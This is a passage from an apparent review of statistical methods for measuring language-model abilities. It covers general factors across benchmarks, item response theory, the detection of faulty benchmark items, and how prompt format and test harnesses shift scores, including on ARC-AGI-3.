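| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% (of three factors) | Total variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% (general plus one smaller factor) | Total variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% (one factor) | Total variance |
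| Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% (first principal component) | Total variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% (of five factors) | Shared variance |

The 33% in the top row is not directly comparable with the rest, because rotation spread the variance over three factors. The tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, so an unrotated analysis would probably have produced a large first factor too.

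### What rises and falls

The 90% figure comes from a paper that David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute published in April 2026. The G in its title is the first principal component of the benchmark scores. Models' scores on G rose throughout the period that Krakauer studied, but the share of the variance that G explains rose and fell. This share measures how closely scores on different benchmarks move together.

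Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the possible scores were missing, so the main analysis covers only the 19 models with scores on all five of MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). Krakauer then divided the models by release date. An analysis without GPQA Diamond included a few more models.

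| Release date | Share explained, four benchmarks | Share explained, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 79% (3 models) | – |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (8 models) | 92% (7 models) |
| April to September 2024 | 80% (7 models) | 77% (7 models) |
| After September 2024 | 64% (4 models) | – |

Krakauer's explanation is that developers at first took the same approach, training larger models on more data, which improved everything together. They then began to specialise, building models that reason at length before answering, use tools or concentrate on code.

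There are too few models to establish this. Three or four models are not enough to estimate how four benchmarks correlate, and Krakauer treats the last period as descriptive only. The two middle periods being compared have seven models each. Krakauer argues that the fall from 92% to 77% must be real because models released within a few months of each other differ little in age. That addresses the effect of release date, but the fall could still be due to chance. The average score also rose from 59% to 80% between these periods. As models approach the top of a benchmark, their scores bunch together and correlate less with other scores, so some of the fall could come from the tests being too easy for the newer models. In parallel analysis, no second component ever exceeded the level expected from random data.

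The paper gives better evidence on whether G exists only because newer models are better at everything. For each benchmark, Krakauer fitted a straight line to scores by release date, then analysed how far each model lay above or below the line. The average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the share explained by the first component fell from 90% to 77%, but all the correlations stayed positive. Progress over time therefore accounts for part of the general factor in these 19 models, but a model that scored above the trend for its release date on one benchmark usually did so on the others.

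Krakauer also subtracted G from the scores and found that seven of the ten correlations between the leftover scores were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer interprets these as trade-offs, in which models get better at one kind of task and worse at another. But subtracting a principal component produces negative correlations almost automatically. The loadings on G were nearly equal, so each model's five leftover scores must add up to about zero, and a model with a positive leftover on one benchmark must have a negative one elsewhere. Five equally variable quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25, so −0.24 is no evidence that improving a model's knowledge makes it worse at coding.

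### Why scores might rise together

A general factor summarises correlations, and several different causes could produce the same ones.

The simplest explanation for the general factor is a single ability that every benchmark draws on. On this view, a model relies partly on the same ability to solve a legal puzzle and a programming problem, and the general factor measures how much of that ability the model has.

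A second possibility is that there are many small skills and no general one. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed this for human intelligence in 1916. Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills, and each test draws on a random 60 of them. Two tests will have about 36 skills in common, so their scores will correlate at about 36/60 = 0.60, although no skill is general. Krakauer mentions two related theories, one in which abilities strengthen each other as they develop and another in which different tasks call on overlapping mental processes. In all three theories, the general factor summarizes the scores statistically but does not cause them.

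Model size and training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) offer another explanation. Here are invented scores for eight models, four small and four large, on two tests that have nothing in common except that large models do better on both:

| | Spelling test | Map-reading test |
|---|---|---|
| Small model 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Small model 2 | 30 | 50 |
| Small model 3 | 50 | 30 |
| Small model 4 | 50 | 50 |
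| Large model 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Large model 2 | 60 | 80 |
| Large model 3 | 80 | 60 |
| Large model 4 | 80 | 80 |

The two tests are uncorrelated among the small models and among the large ones, but their correlation across all eight models is 0.69. A factor analysis of many such tests would find a strong general factor, which would be model size.

The models in real samples vary widely in size. Burnell and colleagues used models with 410 million to 530 billion parameters, and the logarithm of size correlated 0.70 with their comprehension factor, 0.51 with reasoning and 0.49 with language modelling. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, parameter count correlated 0.54 with the general factor. Most of the gain in that factor came below about 10 billion parameters, and size accounted for roughly a quarter of its variance overall. Differences in release date can also strengthen correlations between benchmarks.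 Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that benchmarks covering a long period with few models will correlate more strongly, since models released years apart differ on almost any task.

Developers train on overlapping collections of internet text, as Krakauer notes, but text that all the models share cannot explain why some score higher than others. Differences in the data could explain this, if some developers have more or better text that helps on every benchmark, or if they train their models on many kinds of test question. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, counts against such practice as the main cause, because giving all models equal practice made benchmarks agree more.

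The tests' shared format could also create a general factor (a method effect), since 11 of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests are multiple-choice. Near-copies among the models are a less likely cause, because Ilić and Gignac obtained similar results from differently filtered samples of 591, 1,599 and 2,415 models.

### Controlling for model size

Kearns made the most direct attempt to separate ability from size, using 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of results for downloadable models. The scores came from 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks on which earlier models had done worse than the average person. The 19 include detecting sarcasm, working out what shape a piece of code draws, and tracking objects as people swap them. All were multiple-choice, and the scoring software counted the option letter to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer.

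The average Spearman correlation between tasks was 0.64. It reached 0.93 for two tasks that involve looking up facts about listed objects, and was as low as 0.11 between a task on judging statements about sport and one on working out who is lying. Kearns then predicted each task's scores from parameter count alone, using an S-shaped curve. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance, depending on the task. The average correlation between the tasks' residuals was 0.48.

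Controlling for size thus removed a quarter of the average correlation. This is consistent with size explaining part of the correlation and something else explaining the rest. The rest need not reflect an ability. It could reflect differences in training compute or data quality, which Kearns did not adjust for. Parameter count is a crude measure of the resources behind a model, because developers can train two models of the same size on very different amounts of text.

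Treating size purely as a confound is also a problem, because extra parameters may improve scores by giving a model greater general ability. If so, removing the effect of size also removes part of that ability. Adjusting children's test scores for age would likewise hide much of the real growth in their reasoning. We would expect correlations to fall after controlling for size whether the general factor is an artefact of size or size works through general ability.

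### Does the dominant factor disappear?

Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor reported by Ilić and Gignac is best explained as a proxy for model size. Parallel analysis of the 19 tasks suggested five factors. In an ordinary factor analysis, one of these accounted for 72% of the shared variance and another for 16%. The larger one had the largest loading on 15 of the 19 tasks, and size explained 47% of its variance. Kearns then built a structured capabilities model, in which size influences the factors and the factors influence the scores. In this model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%, so none dominated.

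However, the structured model differs from the ordinary one in two ways. It includes size, and it also transforms the scores. Apart from rescaling, the transformation replaces a score B with log[(B − c) / (1 − B)], where c is the score expected from guessing. This reflects the S-shaped relationship between size and performance, and it stretches differences near the guessing rate. With four options, a rise from 30% to 40% counts more than twice as much as a rise from 60% to 70%. To see which change broke up the dominant factor, we need all four combinations:

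| Scores | Size included? | Largest shares of shared variance | Misfit (RMSEA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72%, 16% | 0.088 |
| Raw | Yes | Not reported | 0.089 |
| Transformed | No | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.062 |
| Transformed | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.068 |

RMSEA measures how badly a model reproduces the correlations, so lower values are better. In the third row, which uses transformed scores and no information about size, the dominant factor had already split in almost exactly the same way. Adding size changed one share by one percentage point. The results therefore do not support the claim that including size removes the dominant factor. Figures for raw scores with size included would show the effect of size alone, but they are missing.

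In the structured model, size still explained 38%, 55% and 42% of the variance in the three main factors, compared with 47% for the dominant factor in the ordinary model. This is unsurprising because the structured model treats size as a cause of the factors and does not subtract its effect from them.

Kearns has evidence that size belongs in the model, because the versions with size did better on two standard criteria that reward a good fit and penalise extra parameters. But this shows that size helps to predict scores, which someone who believes in general ability would also expect.

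Even the split is weaker evidence against a general factor than the percentages suggest. The example of the four benchmarks showed that the same data can be described by a general factor or by several correlated ones, and Kearns allowed the factors to correlate. Their shared dependence on model size alone would give the two largest factors a correlation of very roughly 0.46. If the factors correlate strongly, a general factor could still underlie them.

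The three factors may also reflect difficulty more than kinds of ability. According to Kearns, the first covers simple counting and lookup tasks and improves in fairly small models. The second covers sarcasm and everyday causes and improves later, while the third covers tasks with many steps and appears mostly in the largest models. Tasks that become solvable at about the same model size will correlate whatever skills they require. To show that the factors are separate abilities, researchers would need tasks of different kinds but equal difficulty.

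### Can the factors predict new scores?

A description of abilities should help predict performance on tasks that weren't used to find them. Kearns held out each of the 19 tasks in turn and estimated every model's abilities from the other 18. Kearns then fitted the relationship between those abilities and scores on the held-out task using the 80% of models that scored lowest on it, and used that relationship to predict the scores of the top 20%.

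| Basis for the prediction | Average squared error on the top 20% |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.16 |
| Principal components | 1.47 |
| Parameter count alone | 3.56 |

The structured model did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of the total improvement came from one task, working out when somebody was free to visit a place. Kearns's test treated the two sets of errors as unrelated, although both methods predicted the same 19 tasks. A paired test on the published errors is more suitable and gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is still weak evidence of a difference.

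The bottom row of the table is more informative about the general factor. It shows that parameter count predicted scores on a new task much less accurately than scores on 18 other tasks did. If the general factor reflected only parameter count, the two should have predicted about equally well. Something besides parameter count therefore links the scores, which could be training compute, data quality or skill with multiple-choice questions.

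### How much room is left for reasoning

Whatever causes the general factor, it limits how much a reasoning score can add to a measure of overall performance. Suppose a reasoning benchmark has a loading of 0.90 on the general factor and a reliability of 0.95. The general factor then explains 81% of the variance in its scores, and random error explains another 5%. Only 14% is left for reasoning as distinct from overall performance, and features specific to the benchmark account for some of that. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model is strong overall, but poor evidence that it is particularly strong at reasoning.

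The remaining variance can still matter to a buyer choosing among leading models, whose general levels are similar. There is also some evidence that benchmark categories are meaningful. Epoch AI found a median Spearman correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. This gap is modest, but larger than the gap of less than 0.01 that Desai and colleagues found for capabilities in their 56 benchmarks. Some of Epoch AI's correlations are very uncertain because it included pairs of benchmarks with as few as five models in common.

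A general factor also depends on which tests the researchers include. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use on people, including picture puzzles in which the test-taker infers a pattern and supplies the missing piece. Among the handful of models they tested, scores on these puzzles correlated only 0.09 with an average of 11 standard benchmarks. They correlated 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract visual patterns, although only six models had scores on both. If larger samples confirm these correlations, the single factor in the ten standard benchmarks may partly reflect how similar those benchmarks are, and a wider range of tests could reveal abilities that those benchmarks do not separate.

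## What individual questions measure

Different sets of right answers can produce the same average score. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), gives an example. Its version of the safety benchmark WildJailbreak contains 2,000 harmful requests, which a model should refuse, and 250 harmless ones, which it should answer. If every item counts equally, a model that refuses everything gets 2,000 items right, and so does a model that refuses 1,750 of the harmful requests and answers all the harmless ones. Both score 89%, although the first model does not distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

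To see such differences, researchers have to analyse the items one by one. They can do this with item response theory, a family of statistical models that predict success on each item from the test-taker's ability and the item's properties.

### Difficulty and discrimination

The simplest of these, the Rasch model, gives each language model an ability θ and each item a difficulty b:

P(right answer) = σ(θ − b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

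The function σ turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, and researchers often place it at the average ability.

Items also differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones. A second equation adds a discrimination, a, for each item:

P(right answer) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here are the chances of success on an item with a difficulty of 1, for two models and two possible discriminations:

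| | Model with θ = 0 | Model with θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 27% | 73% |
| a = 2 | 12% | 88% |

The item with the higher discrimination provides more evidence about which model is stronger. If discrimination were zero, both models would have the same chance of answering correctly. If it were negative, the weaker model would have the better chance, which usually means the item is flawed.

Nobody can observe abilities or difficulties directly, so software finds the values that make the observed answers most probable. Suppose three items have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and a language model solves the first two but not the third. Under the Rasch model, the probability of this result is 0.27 if the language model's ability is 0, 0.32 if it is 1, and 0.23 if it is 2. The probability is highest at an ability of about 0.8, so the software uses that as the estimate. In practice the difficulties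 are also unknown, and the software estimates them at the same time from many models' answers.

### Items that need several abilities

Both equations assume that a single ability affects every answer. *An Introduction to Multidimensional IRT with mirt*, a psychometrics text, gives the example of a mathematics test that mixes fluent calculation with conceptual reasoning. Treating such a test as a measure of one ability can distort the scores, and especially conclusions about growth. With two abilities, the equation becomes:

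P(right answer) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)

Each ability has its own discrimination, and d sets the overall difficulty. Suppose an item has discriminations of 1.5 for reasoning and 1 for knowledge, and d is 1. A model with reasoning of 2 and knowledge of 0 has an 88% chance of answering correctly, and so does a model with reasoning of 0 and knowledge of 3. If the item did not depend on knowledge, the first model's chance would still be 88%, but the second's would drop to 27%.

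This equation lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. That is reasonable when a model can either work out the answer or remember it, but less so when the answer depends on a fact that reasoning cannot supply.

The assumption that a test measures one ability fits some tests much better than others, even among the exam subjects in MMLU. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), the correlations between items typically differed from what a single factor would produce by 0.07 for high school psychology, 0.17 for high school mathematics, and even more for abstract algebra.

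### What Ai2 found inside safety benchmarks

BenchMIRT is a method based on the equation with several abilities. Ai2 fitted it to the results of 100 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on 16 benchmarks, six for general reasoning and ten for safety, with more than 34,000 items in total. The fit used no information about what each benchmark was meant to measure. The analysis produced two dominant dimensions, which Ai2 called general reasoning and safety, and the same two appeared each time Ai2 repeated it from scratch.

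The table shows how scores on some of the benchmarks correlated with the two dimensions.

| Benchmark | "General reasoning" | "Safety" |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| MATH | 0.70 | −0.41 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.14 | −0.90 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| XSTest (harmful and harmless requests) | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| WMDP (knowledge useful for weapons) | −0.89 | 0.21 |

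The direction of a dimension is arbitrary in these analyses. Higher values on this one evidently indicate less safe models, so the negative figures in the last column do not mean that safer models did worse on safety benchmarks.

WildJailbreak as a whole followed the safety dimension because 89% of its requests are harmful. Its harmless requests were more closely related to general reasoning. HarmBench was also mixed. Its standard items, such as a request to write a phishing email, followed the safety dimension, as did items that supply context and ask the model to act on it. Its copyright items, such as a request for song lyrics, followed safety much less, possibly because a model can only reproduce lyrics it remembers, however willing it is.

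Ai2 counts both refusals and wrong answers as good results on WMDP. WMDP scores had a very strong negative correlation with general reasoning and no significant correlation with the safety dimension, which they should have followed if refusals explained most of the differences between models. Among these models, a good WMDP score therefore mostly indicates a lack of knowledge. Scores on BBQ, the bias benchmark discussed earlier, correlated positively with general reasoning (0.85).

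Ai2 tested BenchMIRT by hiding some answers and having it predict them. It predicted 79% correctly, compared with 70% for a method that assumes a model does equally well on every item of a benchmark. However, plain average scores were slightly better at ranking models by their performance on hidden items. BenchMIRT's extra detail is therefore more useful for finding out what a benchmark contains than for deciding which model is best.

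### Naming the dimensions

People name each dimension by looking at the items with the highest discriminations. "General reasoning" is a debatable name for Ai2's first dimension, because WMDP, which is largely a test of knowledge, had one of the strongest correlations with it. "General capability" would fit the results at least as well.

The number of dimensions also depends on the researchers and the benchmarks they choose. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. They found three factors, which they called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, whereas Ai2 had found one safety dimension. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined HarmBench alone and rejected the idea that a single dimension explains the answers. These results are compatible, because differences among safety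 items look small when the set of benchmarks also includes mathematics and science.

*From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analyses the results of 5,055 models on 858 items, with the number of factors set to three in advance. Mathematics items from GSM8K were prominent on the first factor, items from HellaSwag about how everyday scenes continue on the second, and items from TruthfulQA about popular misconceptions on the third. The researchers named the factors quantitative reasoning, procedural commonsense and misconception resistance. But when each factor corresponds to one benchmark, it could equally represent that benchmark's format or style of question. To justify a name like "quantitative reasoning", the researchers would need to show that the factor also predicts results on mathematics items from other sources.

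### Finding faulty items

Item statistics can reveal mistakes in a benchmark. *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 66 models' results on each of 567 MMLU items with their scores on the remaining items. On some items, the models that did well on the rest of the test did worse than the others.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) presents a search method based on this idea. It starts from the common practice of reporting only how many items a language model got right. That number captures everything the answers reveal about ability only if it doesn't matter which items were right, which is true only under the Rasch model. In the Rasch model, the chance of success on every item rises with ability, so a language model that solves one item is more likely to solve any other, and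 no two items should correlate negatively except by chance. An item that correlates weakly or negatively with the rest is therefore suspect.

Truong and colleagues applied the method to nine benchmarks and had reviewers check the 50 most suspicious items in each. The reviewers included two licensed medical professionals and a native Thai speaker. They confirmed faults in 42 of the 50 items (84%) on the benchmark where the method worked best, and in fewer on the others.

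Some of the faults were in the scoring. One GSM8K item asks for a total price, and the scoring software accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Other items were wrong or ambiguous. In a Thai exam question, text-recognition software had apparently misread a seven as a three, leaving no correct option. A safety item asked for a story about a scheming "bird", slang for a woman, and models that wrote about an actual bird scored better.

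Such faults can change a model's ranking. Truong and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on GSM8K before an earlier team revised the benchmark, and second afterwards.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a similar search of 20,986 items using 114 models. According to its abstract, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items were probably mislabelled. This figure is not directly comparable with the 84%, because the researchers checked the items against what they call weak reference labels.

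Neither method can prove that an item is faulty. Truong and colleagues note that sound items may correlate negatively when a benchmark measures several abilities. In WildJailbreak, a model that readily refuses will do well on harmful requests and badly on harmless ones, so the harmless ones could easily look faulty. Deleting them would make the benchmark more consistent but would remove its only check on models that refuse everything. Someone therefore has to read the flagged items before removing any.

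### Rating what each item demands

Item response theory infers models' abilities from their answers. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, start from the items instead. Their method, ADeLe, rates each item from 0 to 5 on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, attention and several fields of knowledge. For example, a basic arithmetic problem rates low on quantitative reasoning, while an Olympiad-level proof rates high. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the items using written descriptions of each level.

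The ratings can be used to test a benchmark's content directly. Items in a logical reasoning benchmark should cover a wide range of levels on the logic scale and make few other demands. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary by one of the institutions behind the study, reports that many benchmarks fail this test. Some reasoning benchmarks also require a lot of specialised knowledge, and others contain only items of similar difficulty. This could partly explain why people disagree about whether language models can reason, since the same model may score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on a more demanding one.

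For each of 15 language models, the researchers then set the ability score on each scale to the level at which the model has a 50% chance of success. This corresponds to the point in the Rasch model where ability equals difficulty. Each language model's score depends only on its own results, whereas a factor score can change when researchers add or remove other models.

If the ratings capture what items demand, they should predict which new items a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model and measured its success by AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect prediction). On items similar to the training items, the 18 ratings gave an average AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.73 for a single rating of general difficulty. In the hardest test, which used unfamiliar material, the 18 ratings had a much smaller advantage, with an AUC of 0.75 compared with 0.71 for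 the best of the simpler rating schemes. Microsoft's figure of about 88% accuracy refers to models such as GPT-4o, the most predictable of the 15.

GPT-4o's ratings generally agreed with those of a human panel that rated 50 items on each scale. Zhou and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o's disagreements with the panel were correlated with its own failures on the items. The correlation averaged close to zero (−0.06) but ranged from −0.35 to 0.38 across scales, so rating errors may matter on some of them. Replacing GPT-4o with Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, lowered the average AUC only from 0.84 to 0.80.

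### Does an item work the same way for everyone?

All these methods assume that an item has the same difficulty and discrimination for every test-taker, which is called item-level measurement invariance. Suppose an item has a difficulty of 0 for one model family and 1 for another, because the second family has trouble with its wording. Two models with an ability of 0.5, one from each family, would then have a 62% and a 38% chance of success, respectively. If many items favour the same family, its total score will be higher without any advantage in ability.

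To test for this, researchers match models from two families on the rest of the benchmark and compare how often each family passes the item in question. The items used for matching must be fair, which is hard to establish. The comparison also requires many models. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* compares 21 models from OpenAI with 11 from Anthropic. Even if the models were independent and equally able, with an expected pass rate of 60% in each group, the difference between the two groups' pass rates would have a margin of error of about 36 percentage points. The paper says that its estimates have not been shown to be adequate for such small groups.

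Invariance between people and models can fail at an earlier stage, if answers that go together in people do not go together in models. Psychologists call the way answers group together the latent structure of a test. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, gave two established personality questionnaires to three language models and compared the latent structures with people's. They concluded that the questionnaires do not measure similar constructs in models, and that the constructs may not exist in models at all. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) cites similar evidence and examines what structure emerges when many different models answer human questionnaires.

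*Rating the Raters*, a paper from August 2026, found that a scale built from people's judgements only partly applies to language models' judgements. People and models judged comments on criteria for hate speech (the items), such as whether a comment dehumanises a group or supports violence or genocide, to measure how hateful each comment was (the construct). The researchers built one scale from the people's judgements and another from the models'. The two scales put the comments in nearly the same order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.92. But models had a much higher threshold for the three most severe criteria, so they applied them only to more hateful comments. Interpreting the models' judgements on the human scale would underestimate how hateful those comments were. A high correlation between two sets of scores therefore does not establish invariance.

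### Separating ability from leaderboard effects

A public leaderboard adds further influences on scores, such as who submitted a model and how they tuned it. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, estimated these effects for more than 4,000 models and six benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard. They divided the variance in scores among four features and their combinations:

| Source of variance | Share |
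|---|---|
| Which benchmark it was | 43% |
| Who contributed the model | 9% |
| The model's architecture | 4% |
| Type of tuning or deployment | 2% |
| Combinations of these | 27% |
| Everything else | 15% |

The first figure mostly reflects differences in difficulty between benchmarks, which do not affect the ranking of models. Contributors account for about 15% of the remaining variance. This may reflect real differences in model quality, because some contributors may have better data or methods. Hardy and colleagues treat it as noise only when the question is about something else, such as which architecture is best.

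Hardy and colleagues then modelled each answer as depending on a general ability and an ability specific to its benchmark. General ability rose strongly and consistently with model size, but the abilities specific to GPQA and BBH, two benchmarks of difficult reasoning, hardly rose. They take this as a sign that greater size does little for complex reasoning. But the specific abilities are what remains after the analysis removes general ability, which may include most of what people mean by reasoning.

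Ranking the models by estimated general ability instead of average score left about 90% of the top tenth in that group, but only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1% stayed there. Some reordering is natural, because the average also rewards strengths specific to one benchmark, such as following precise formatting instructions. A top place on this leaderboard is still weak evidence that a model has the greatest general ability.

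### The data these methods need

The shortage of independent models to test also limits item response theory. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 situations in which they knew the true abilities and difficulties. Traditional estimation methods sometimes failed on large benchmarks. Faster methods could handle them, but their estimates of items and rankings were sometimes unreliable when there were few models or when abilities did not follow a bell curve. This is a reason for caution about BenchMIRT's results for single items. With two abilities, each item has three unknown numbers, and Ai2 estimated them from at most 100 answers. BenchMIRT's findings about large groups of items, such as the harmful requests in WildJailbreak, are more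 secure. All the models it covers date from March 2025 or earlier, so newer ones might show a different pattern.

The necessary data are often not public, because developers publish only total scores. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues argue that researchers should release the results for every item, and they have started a collection called OpenEval. It contains more than 225,000 items from 64 benchmarks and over 8 million responses, an average of about 36 per item.

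Some researchers object that published items will end up in training data. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues reply that secrecy gives an advantage to whoever holds the items, and that open data would help others detect this contamination. Ai2 warns that someone could also use item statistics to remove the most informative safety questions and create a test that an unsafe model would pass.

Publishing results under item numbers, without the text, would be a partial compromise that lets outsiders find suspicious items but not explain them. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues analysed 1,000 simple deduction items from the bAbI benchmark, which ask which animal a character is afraid of, and found that the items formed three clusters. The statistics alone did not explain the clusters, but the stored answers showed that they largely matched which animal was correct. Some models apparently tended to pick a particular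 animal, such as the wolf, whatever the premises implied.

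## Answer format, prompt wording, test setup and memorised questions

Some bAbI questions are about which animal a character fears, and a model that always answers "wolf" will sometimes be right without any deduction. Researchers can measure the influence of such habits by changing one feature of a test and retesting the same models on the same problems. If scores change by more than they do between repeated runs, that feature is probably the cause.

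We can write a model's score as a sum of three parts:

score = the model's general level + a shift for all models + an extra shift for this model

A change in format can shift every model's score by the same amount, which makes statements such as "it solves 60% of these problems" wrong but leaves the ranking intact. Particular models' scores may also shift by an extra amount, which can change the ranking. Testing one model in two formats gives only the sum of these two shifts, so separating them requires testing several models.

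### Answer options and their order

Multiple-choice options let a model guess, work backwards from the choices, or notice that the correct option is worded differently from the rest. Researchers can check for such differences in wording by hiding the question and showing only the options. If the correct answer is equally likely to be in any of four positions, a score well above 25% means that the options contain clues to the answer. Removing the options prevents guessing among them, but the benchmark then needs a new rule for scoring free answers, so two features change at once.

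The effect of option order is easier to isolate. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 items and picks the first option for the other 40. It scores 70 if the first option is correct for 25% of those 40, but 76 if it is correct for 40% of them and 64 if it is correct for 10%. Researchers can remove this effect by presenting each item four times, with the correct answer in a different position each time, and giving credit only if the model is right every time. The model scores 60 under this rule.

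Even the labels on the options can change a model's answers. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, describes a 2025 experiment by Oh and Demberg on moral dilemmas. Earlier research had found that GPT models seemed to prefer saving more lives, and saving people over animals. When Oh and Demberg changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", many of these preferences reversed. This is strong evidence against treating the original answers as the models' moral values. It is weaker evidence about mathematics tests, because new labels are more likely to change an answer when the model has almost no preference between the options than when it has calculated the answer.

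### Extracting the answer

Scoring software has to extract the answer from a model's output. To test how the extraction rule affects scores, researchers can save the outputs and score them again with a different rule. Any difference in scores cannot come from the models' behaviour, because the outputs are the same.

Some formatting faults affect nearly every model alike. For example, the two-word answers in bAbI lowered the scores of most models that Desai and colleagues tested by about the same amount, at most 5.2 points each. The GSM8K rule that accepted "$7" but not "$7.00" penalises only the models that write prices with the decimals, so it can change the ranking.

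Whether such a failure is irrelevant depends on how the answer is used. A person would accept either price, but a program that passes the answer to another program may need one exact format. Following the format is then part of the task, although it is still a separate skill from arithmetic.

### Rewording the question

To test the effect of wording, researchers write several versions of each item that require the same steps and are equally hard to solve. GSM-Symbolic (2024), the best-known early example, turned GSM8K problems into templates and varied the names and numbers. Scores fell, especially when the researchers added an irrelevant sentence. The models tested are now out of date, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current ones. Researchers also need to choose the new numbers carefully, because changing 7 to 7,368 makes a multiplication harder as well as less familiar.

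Lin reports that trivial changes to a prompt, such as extra spaces, different punctuation or reordered worked examples, have changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. This is a maximum from studies published between 2024 and 2025, not a typical effect. Psychologists would call the problem low parallel-forms reliability, meaning that equivalent versions of a test give different scores.

A defender of the original score might reply that coping with different wordings is part of reasoning, so a model that fails a reworded problem never understood it. This is often right, for instance when only the names in a problem have changed. But the reply supports a different way of scoring, not the score from a single wording. Here are two invented models, each tested on 100 items in five wordings:

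| | Average score over the five wordings | Items right in all five |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 70 | 70 |
| Model Q | 75 | 50 |

If robustness is part of the construct, the right-hand column is the better measure and P is ahead. If the construct is the ability to solve the problem once the wording is clear to the model, Q may be ahead. A benchmark with one wording cannot distinguish the two cases, because Q could score well above or below 75 on it. Before they see the results, designers therefore need to decide which changes a competent test-taker should cope with. These clearly include changes of name, but not ambiguous rewordings, since a careful person might also answer those differently.

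### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around the model

The software around a model, called a harness or scaffold, supplies the prompt, passes the model's actions to the test, and controls which earlier messages the model still receives. It may also provide tools, such as a way to run code.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is a clear example of the influence of test setup. It consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The model sees each game as a grid of colours and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score is based on how many actions the model needs on each level, compared with a baseline from people playing for the first time. A score of 100% means that the model completed every level in no more actions than the baseline.

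OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a controlled comparison of two test setups for one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the benchmark's public games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only a record of moves and brief notes, and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises older material instead of dropping it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model also spent less time thinking before each action, because it no longer had to work out the game afresh. OpenAI does not report a score for either change alone, so their separate contributions are unknown.

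Other software raised the same model's score much further. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan. The model scored 95.35% on the public games. When a game scored below 80, they reran it at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, which inflates the score but is unlikely to explain most of the rise.

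ARC Prize now reports two scores for some models, one from its standard harness and one from its provider adapter. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The provider adapter preserves private reasoning and uses compaction, much as OpenAI had done. The table's results for GPT-6 Astra, at maximum reasoning effort, come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Those for the other three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

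| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

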